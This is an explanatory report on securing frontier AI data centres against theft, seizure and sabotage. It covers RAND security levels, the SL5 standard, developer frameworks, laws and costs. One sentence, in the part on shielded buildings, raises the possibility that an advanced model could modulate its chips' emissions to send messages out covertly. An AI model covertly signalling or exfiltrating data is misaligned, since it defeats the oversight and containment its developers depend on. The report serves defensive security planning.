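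The Dutch could take control of the company in days, but not of its production in China. A Gulf state that seized an American company's cluster would be in a similar position. It would have the building, the power supply and the chips, but American companies would still control software updates and replacement parts. The United States could also withdraw the export rules that have let the Emirates' AI company G42 buy advanced chips without a licence since July 2026. Seizure would therefore be worthwhile only if the host valued the cluster more than everything it expected to buy later. However, Winter-Levy argues that building in the region makes the United States too dependent on other countries, and each cluster there gives the host more leverage over an American company.

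An army that seizes a facility can't count on its staff or suppliers. Russian troops captured the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station in March 2022. Its last working reactor shut down that September, and the plant sent no electricity to the grid in the next three years. Russia had more success with the more than 400 foreign-owned aircraft it kept in 2022. Its airlines kept flying many of them despite sanctions on parts, partly by taking components from other planes.

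A captured cluster would probably wear out more like the aircraft. If a tenth of the chips failed each year and the captor could replace none, 81 percent would still work after two years and 59 percent after five. The captor could also strip broken servers for parts. So a lack of spare chips alone would not stop the captor from using the cluster, at least before the chips became obsolete. The shared power and cooling systems are more like the reactor, because a failure in them can stop the whole cluster at once.

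A developer's own government can seize its training infrastructure most easily. In April 1952, President Truman seized most of America's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The companies' managers kept running the mills until the Supreme Court ended the seizure eight weeks later by ruling it unlawful. The mills kept their workers, electricity and suppliers, which neither a foreign host government nor an occupier can rely on.

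Russia came closer to seizing data centers after the October strikes. On November 2, 2026, President Putin ordered private data centers to reserve 10 percent of their capacity for the state, with a special commission to decide when to use it, according to Meduza's *Putin orders private data centers in Russia to reserve 10%* (2026). Owners may use the reserve until the commission calls for it, and then have 24 hours to hand it over, according to *Russian private data center facilities face strict new rules following Putin orders* (Udinmwen, 2026). They keep ownership of their buildings. The decree is meant to keep Russian information services running and isn't aimed at AI training, but it gives the state a claim on privately owned computing power that it doesn't have to capture.

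### What locks and off-switches leave to a captor

A captor may want the weights, the machines or both, and different protections apply to each. If a company encrypts its stored weights and keeps the key in another country, the captor gets files it cannot read. Cutting the power erases the working copy, because the chips' memory soon loses its contents. But a captor who seizes the site while it is running and keeps the power on may be able to read the weights from that memory, where they are unencrypted even under confidential computing.

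Destroying an encryption key is much faster than erasing the data it protects. Overwriting a petabyte (1,000 terabytes) at 10 gigabytes per second takes about 28 hours, but deleting a short key takes moments and makes every file encrypted with it unreadable. The owner loses nothing permanently if another copy of the weights is stored safely elsewhere. Deleting the key only works if the captors haven't already copied it or the unencrypted files, and if an employee is willing and able to give the order with armed men in the building. An automatic system wouldn't need the employee, but a saboteur could trigger it to stop the cluster.

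A captor could still use the machines by wiping the storage and installing its own model or a freely downloadable one. To prevent this, the owner needs a way to disable the chips remotely. According to DatacenterDynamics, the MAIM proposal includes chips that deactivate in the wrong country or need periodic authorisation, and limits on how many chips can work together.

In 2022, Russian troops took farm machinery worth nearly $5 million from a dealer in occupied Melitopol and sent some of it to Chechnya, where a remote lock kept it from starting, CNN reported at the time. The thieves could still sell it for parts. A similar lock on AI chips could require a new permit every 30 days. Seized chips would then work for another 15 days on average, after which they would also have only scrap value unless the captor found a way around the lock. A state with skilled engineers would have a long time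 to look for one.

| Captor | Encrypted weights, key kept abroad | Chips that need new permits | No outside parts or staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host state | Unreadable, unless local staff have the key | Stop working if the issuer is abroad | Gradual decline, slower if the host has its own engineers |
| Occupying army | Unreadable, unless it captures running machines | Stop working | May be unable to run the site at all |
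| Developer's own government | Little protection, since it can order the company to decrypt them | Little protection if the issuer is in the same country | Doesn't arise |

Remote disabling also creates a new weakness, because anyone who can withhold the permits can stop every cluster that needs them. An attacker who broke into the issuing system, or kept it offline for a month, could do more harm than a drone raid without destroying any hardware. A host state also has a reason to refuse such chips, because the switch that protects the developer from seizure would let a foreign government turn off a $50 billion investment.

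## Security standards and what developers have adopted

Several organisations have tried to list all the protections that a site facing state attackers would need. Builders can work out the cost of meeting such a standard, and auditors can check whether a site meets it. But passing the audit would not show that the site could keep a state out, because the choice of protections is based largely on expert judgement.

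The closest thing to a direct test of security is a red team, a group of attackers the owner hires to break in. If a red team fails in all ten of ten independent attempts, its true chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Also, few red teams have the tools of a top-priority state operation.

RAND presents its security levels as benchmarks. A company could reach the same security with different measures, or adopt every measure and still fall short. RAND's experts agreed more about which measures belong at each level than about which ones contribute most to security, so a developer that wants to save money can't tell from the list which measures it can safely leave out.

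### From SL3 to SL5

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. The table gives a selection of what RAND adds at each of the top three.

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should stop | Criminal gangs and insiders | Most state operations | Most top-priority state operations |
| Access to weights | Only through software that makes copying difficult | Only through specialised hardware, which limits outgoing data | Completely isolated network, except for copies in production use |
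| Staff | Programme against insider threats | Occasional integrity tests | Supervised access for everyone |
| Suppliers | As secure as the company itself | Hardware that has passed a code audit | In-house or extremely reliable sources only |
| Testing | Elite outside team that can see the design | Repeated attempts to steal the weights | Company's own search for unknown flaws |
| Independent layers of defense | 2 | 4 | 8 |

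SL3 mainly requires a company to reduce the number of places where an attacker can interact with the system. RAND tells companies to assume that the attacker already has unexpected access, perhaps as an employee, so a second layer of defense has to hold if the first fails. The company also has to monitor its whole supply chain, including the air conditioning.

SL4 requires a company to stop trusting software and general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. The limit on outgoing data has to be built into the hardware, because a state may know of a flaw in a program that enforces it. RAND warns that this may change how companies lay out their data centers, and that SL4 reduces convenience and productivity much more than the levels below it. A company at SL4 also vets its investors.

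SL5 puts security ahead of keeping the system running. Engineers may not plug an outside device into the isolated network, even to fix a fault that has stopped production. Encryption keys have no recovery procedure, so a thief cannot exploit one, but a saboteur who destroyed every copy of a key would make the data it protects unrecoverable.

If the layers were independent and each stopped half of all attacks, two layers would let through 25 percent and eight would let through about 0.4 percent. A weakness that the layers share would again undo much of that gain.

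### The SL5 Standard

RAND left several of its SL5 measures for others to develop. The SL5 Task Force, which Thiergart leads with Philip Reiner, has started to turn RAND's list into a specification. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the task force's participants include decision-makers at AI companies, chip suppliers, data center operators and people from government.

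The first version of the group's SL5 Standard (2026) adds requirements to 43 controls in SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes. The task force started with what companies have to plan years ahead, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting, and left the rest for later versions.

Under the standard, all work on protected models takes place on a network with no outside connection. Within that network, the machines that hold the weights sit in separate enclaves. Researchers can send approved code into an enclave and receive results, but they can't read the weights or write code interactively inside it. The standard calls the enclaves "air-gapped", but it uses the term loosely, since controlled data still crosses their boundary.

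The hardware restricts how fast data can leave an enclave, so that copying the weights out would take too long even if nobody noticed. The standard leaves each company to set the limit according to the size of its model. To stay under it, a company could send out only the model's final answer, without the step-by-step reasoning. This approach assumes that the weights are much larger than the useful output, so it will protect future models less if they become smaller without becoming less capable.

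The buildings follow American rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. They have no wireless devices and normally no windows. The racks in the enclaves need shielding that weakens radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power, partly to stop spies from picking up stray emissions. The task force also considers the possibility that an advanced model could vary its chips' emissions to send messages out.

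Every job gets one of five sensitivity levels. Only people at the highest level may enter the protected area without an escort, and two of them must be there at all times. Staff fill in a version of the US government's security clearance form, and the company screens them again every 13 to 18 months. The task force concedes that a private company can't vet people as thoroughly as a government, and says companies may need official help to meet the threat.

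The chips must keep their memory hidden from the server's main processor, encrypt what they send each other, resist tampering and run only code with a valid signature. Chip makers have to build in these features before they send a design to the factory. A company generally can't add them to chips it already owns, which is one reason the task force says work must start now for SL5 to be possible by 2028 or 2029.

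The task force wants American AI companies to be able to activate SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. That would be quick for such a large change, but waiting to start until a company has a dangerous model would still be risky. The best open models recently trailed the closed ones by about four months, so much of the model's lead could be gone before the full protections were working. An intruder already on the network when the company decided would also have months to act.

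### Training across several sites

The standard lists several unsolved problems. Nobody yet knows how to screen incoming data reliably for poisoned documents, although the standard requires every file to pass such a screen. Suitable chips may not be ready in time. Privacy laws in states such as California may restrict the monitoring of staff. The standard also allows a company to certify its own building, and it is unclear how much assurance this provides.

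Training one model at several sites may be the hardest problem, because each enclave has to fit within a single facility and direct network connections between enclaves are not allowed. Anything too large for the outbound limit has to be moved on encrypted drives.

At 16 bits per weight, a model with a trillion weights produces about two terabytes of corrections each time its sites synchronise. In ordinary training, that happens at every step, perhaps every few seconds. DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023, lets each group of chips work alone for about 500 steps. At an assumed ten seconds a step, couriers would still have to exchange drives about 17 times a day. Sending the data from one synchronisation over a link limited to one megabit per second would take about half a year.

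A company could avoid the problem by building one very large site, but that would give a saboteur a single target. It could also relax the rule between sites, but then the fast connection that training needs would be an attractive route for theft. The standard leaves this choice open, so it doesn't yet show how a company could spread training across sites to survive missile strikes and still meet SL5.

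### A secure site for serving models

In 2024, RAND considered SL5 out of reach. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes an SL5 facility for running trained models and concludes that companies could build one today with proven technology.

The design divides the facility into strictly separated parts and joins them with data diodes, devices that physically let data pass in only one direction. Engineers would mathematically prove that the parts that most need to be reliable are correct. A request could enter by one route and the answer leave by another, and neither route would give an outsider a two-way connection to the machines that hold the weights.

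The two conclusions are compatible because the newer design gives up much of what makes a commercial service useful. Comer, of RAND, and Young outlined similar choices in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (March 2026). Their data center would run intermittently, tolerate delays, use fixed software without networking, and have very few people on site. They started with the losses the owner most wants to prevent and removed every unnecessary step and feature. They concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data center has limited potential.

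RAND recommends such sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It also recommends starting detailed design and prototyping now, so "can be built today" refers only to the components. No one appears to have built a complete site and tested its security by attacking it.

A small service of this kind is easier to isolate than either training or a public service, for different reasons.

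| | Small isolated service | Training run | Public service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Fixed | Change at every step | Fixed until the next release |
| Software | Fixed | Engineers change it constantly | Changes often |
| Incoming data | Short requests from approved users | A vast amount of text, much of it from the web | Requests from anybody |
| Outgoing data | Little | Little, apart from the finished model | Often hundreds of gigabytes a day |
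| People who need access | Few | Researchers following the run | Operators at many sites |

Size also makes a training cluster harder to secure than a service that only runs a model. A two-terabyte model fits in the memory of about a dozen 192-gigabyte chips, although a working service needs more chips. Engineers can design a special building for a few racks and prove that the most important components are correct. A training cluster is far larger, and its software changes too often for such proofs.

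A secure serving site also does not protect the weights before they arrive, so a spy could still copy them from the cluster where the company trained them. The design would help most if developers trained the model at a site with similar protection and never kept a copy anywhere less secure.

### Standards for everyone else

Most data centers fall far short of SL5, and their owners use older standards that auditors know well. The Foundation for American Innovation compared several of these standards with the needs of a training cluster and concluded that they work for their intended uses but were not designed for AI training. They assume, for example, that a company can inspect traffic at points on its network, but the links between AI chips have no such points and carry data too fast for ordinary monitoring tools. The standards also lack a common vocabulary for incidents such as a poisoned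 training run.

Responding to an alarm is also harder in an AI cluster, because stopping the machines wastes expensive computing time. Under the earlier assumptions, stopping a run at a one-gigawatt site for two days over a false alarm costs the company more than $50 million, and the security chief who ordered it may hesitate the next time.

NIST has begun work on security guidance for AI data centers. Its draft, SP 800-239, was open for comment from July 27 to September 25, 2026. Guo and Tomlinson, who wrote the draft, start from NIST's existing guidance for scientific supercomputers and examine how AI data centers differ. In *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, the law firm Wiley encouraged companies to comment so that the final text would give them enough flexibility.

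One difference is that the AI data center exchanges much more data with outsiders. Guo and Tomlinson suggest that high-security centers could limit how fast data moves in and out. They call their analysis groundwork for later guidelines, and private companies can ignore it. The analysis therefore does not yet give buyers a standard to certify against.

At a workshop that NIST (2026) held in July, Jair Aguirre of RAND spoke on an SL3 standard, Thiergart presented the SL5 Standard, and her colleague Luis Cosio presented rules for shielded work areas. An SL3 standard could affect more companies sooner because it needs no new chips or secret buildings, but it would leave them open to most state operations. The SL5 team is now building mock-ups, according to *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page from the research training programme MATS.

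### What the developers say they do

Leading developers describe their security mainly in safety frameworks, where they promise stronger protection as models become more dangerous. These are the companies' own accounts, and several don't cover attacks by states.

Anthropic says it has applied its ASL-3 security standard since May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The company described more than 100 controls, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must authorise access to the model weights. ASL-3 is meant to stop attackers who don't work for a state. It does not cover attacks by employees with access to systems that process the weights, or by state programmes that specifically target Anthropic. RAND's SL3 does cover insiders, so a company could meet ASL-3 without reaching SL3.

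OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires stronger security for models with "High" capability and lists possible controls, including regular checks by outside auditors. It doesn't tie them to a RAND level. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's scale, recommending about SL2 for a model that gives significant help with weapons of mass destruction and up to SL4 for one that could automate AI research. But DeepMind says its own adoption of these levels may depend on whether other developers adopt them too.

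In its February 2025 framework, Meta promises to restrict access to the most dangerous models and protect them from theft as far as technically feasible and commercially practicable. Meta has also published the weights of many of its models, so attackers can obtain those without stealing them. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, said in August 2025 that its security was enough to stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing its critical model information.

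| Developer | Kind of statement | Position on state attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Says the controls are in place | Excludes states that target it specifically |
| OpenAI | Promises controls, with a list of examples | Sets no level that a state attack must fail against |
| Google DeepMind | Recommends RAND levels for dangerous capabilities | Covers most state operations only at its highest level |
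| Meta | Promises what is feasible and practicable | Names no class of attacker |
| xAI | Says sufficient security is in place | Claims protection only against non-state attackers |

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It now relies more on published plans and risk reports. OpenAI had pledged in its framework to halt development of a model with "Critical" capability until it had specified suitable safeguards and security controls. In 2026, it gave Astra that rating and released a restricted version. Outsiders can't tell from the rating how well the weights are protected.

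Anthropic and OpenAI both have ISO 27001 certificates and SOC 2 reports, which outside auditors issue under two common security standards for businesses. These audits are better evidence than a company's blog post, but the Foundation for American Innovation found that neither standard was designed for AI training. No developer seems to have published an independent audit that places it on RAND's scale. The best public guess is still Thiergart's estimate in *Security* that most developers were between SL2 and SL3 in 2025.

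Developers are also working on protections that their frameworks don't yet require. Anthropic published a design for "confidential inference" with Pattern Labs, now called Irregular. In this design, data stays encrypted except on servers verified to be running trusted software. Anthropic describes it as one component of protecting its weights, but publishing the design doesn't mean Anthropic uses it everywhere.

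Using confidential computing everywhere would be difficult. Jang, in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, points out that Anthropic trains and runs models on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and that Google's chips did not yet support it when she wrote. Using several suppliers makes a company less dependent on any one of them, but it also lets a thief choose the weakest platform that holds a copy of the weights.

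### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with "adequate" cybersecurity. A voluntary code of practice is more specific. Developers that sign it must state which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state, and must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. Meta declined to sign the code and xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, but the law still applies to both.

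Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they secure unreleased weights. The law sets no minimum level of security. A company has to report stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to death or injury, so a theft by a foreign intelligence service that physically harmed no one could remain secret. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the value of a leading model. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

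These laws require companies to put their promises in writing and let regulators punish some broken ones. They don't require protection against a named class of state attacker. A company could comply with California's law by honestly describing modest security and then delivering it.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studied seven American systems for enforcing security rules, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It found that an effective system needs a capable body in charge, clear requirements, a way to check compliance, and penalties or rewards. Where one of these was weak, companies adopted the rules less consistently. The paper then compared four options for AI.

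| Option | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that a government enforces on all high-risk developers | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for developers that sell to the US government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

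The ratings are judgements drawn from other industries. They also depend on the strictest regulator knowing what to require, which is doubtful while experts disagree about what would stop an attack by a state. Mitch and colleagues argue that strict rules make more sense if future AI could cause a catastrophe, and lighter ones if the danger is more modest, so they don't recommend a single option. California's law doesn't fit neatly into any of the four options, because a government enforces it but each company writes most of its own requirements.

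### The price of high security

Nobody has published a full price for SL4 or SL5. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a forum post, mentions "massive investment" and five years of research for SL5, but a summary of the post gives no figure. The task force's target of 2028 or 2029 fits fairly well with RAND's 2024 estimate of about five years. Both timelines depend on starting the lengthy work early.

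A rough calculation can still show which costs are likely to matter most. It uses the one-gigawatt site from the previous section, which costs $50 billion and does $10 billion worth of work a year for five years. All the security figures in this table are assumptions.

| Cost of higher security | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Shielding and stronger buildings add 3 percent to the price of the site | $300 million |
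| 1,000 extra guards, escorts and security engineers at $300,000 each | $300 million |
| Encryption and checks slow the chips by 10 percent | $1 billion |
| The site opens six months late, with its chips already bought | $1 billion |

The walls and guards cost $600 million a year, or 6 percent of the value of the site's work. Lost computing time and the late opening cost more than three times as much. If these proportions are roughly right, the most useful research would make secure chips faster and secure buildings quicker to approve and build. The full set of measures would cost more than the $1.1 billion ceiling in the earlier example of Gordon and Loeb's rule, so that company would buy the walls and guards but not the rest.

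The price of SL5 also depends on when the company decides to adopt it. IAPS notes that security features are simpler and cheaper to include from the start, and that some can't be added later. Closing the same site for six months to refit it would waste $5 billion worth of work. IAPS also reports that AI data center operators in the US raised their spending on physical assets by 40 percent between 2022 and 2024 and planned to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Every site they finish without these features makes a later move to SL5 more expensive.

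Lost research speed is harder to price. Under the SL5 Standard, code has to pass tests and receive a signature before it can run next to the weights. If that adds a day to a four-day experiment, a researcher who needs each result before starting the next experiment completes 20 percent fewer in a year. To limit the delays, the standard allows quick, untested experiments on the wider isolated network, away from the weights. How much research could move there would vary between companies.

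If companies invest at least $200 billion a year in data centers, a shared $1 billion research programme to develop secure chips and outbound limits would cost them at most half a percent of one year's spending.

### Why a company in a race may buy too little

A company that ignores the public's losses spends too little on security, as IAPS also argues. A race makes this worse because the company notices immediately when security measures slow its cluster but may never learn that they prevented a theft. DeepMind's condition that others should act too is a reasonable response, but no developer will act if each waits for the others.

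At present, buyers can't easily tell a company at SL2 from one at SL4, so they have no reason to pay more for the better security. This is partly why IAPS wants a standard, which would let companies prove their security to customers, investors and insurers, and let governments include the standard in their contracts. But a contract changes a company's decision only if it is large enough. A company wouldn't spend $600 million on walls and guards to earn profits of $200 million a year from government work.

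An insurer could offer a lower premium to a company with a certificate. If a theft would cost $10 billion and better security cut the yearly risk from 5 percent to 2 percent, a fair premium would fall from $500 million to $200 million. The $300 million saved would pay for half of the walls and guards. But insurers have almost no past thefts of weights from which to estimate such risks. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has also required its members to exclude some state-backed attacks from cyber policies, so a policy may not cover the attackers that SL5 is meant to stop.

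Governments have stronger tools, such as a rule that binds all leading developers from the same date. The United States could also require foreign sites to meet a security standard before it lets companies export advanced chips to them, as IAPS suggests. This could matter most in places such as the Gulf, where new clusters depend on American chips.

Governments can also provide help that companies can't buy. IAPS wants them to fund research on protected chips and to exchange reports of attacks and near misses with developers. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, wants the government to designate the AI sector as critical infrastructure, which would support similar exchanges. Mitch and colleagues suggest giving developers access to the government's penetration testers and staff vetting. A company that had to meet the SL5 Standard would probably need the vetting most, because it lacks a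 government's access to intelligence about whom a job applicant really works for.
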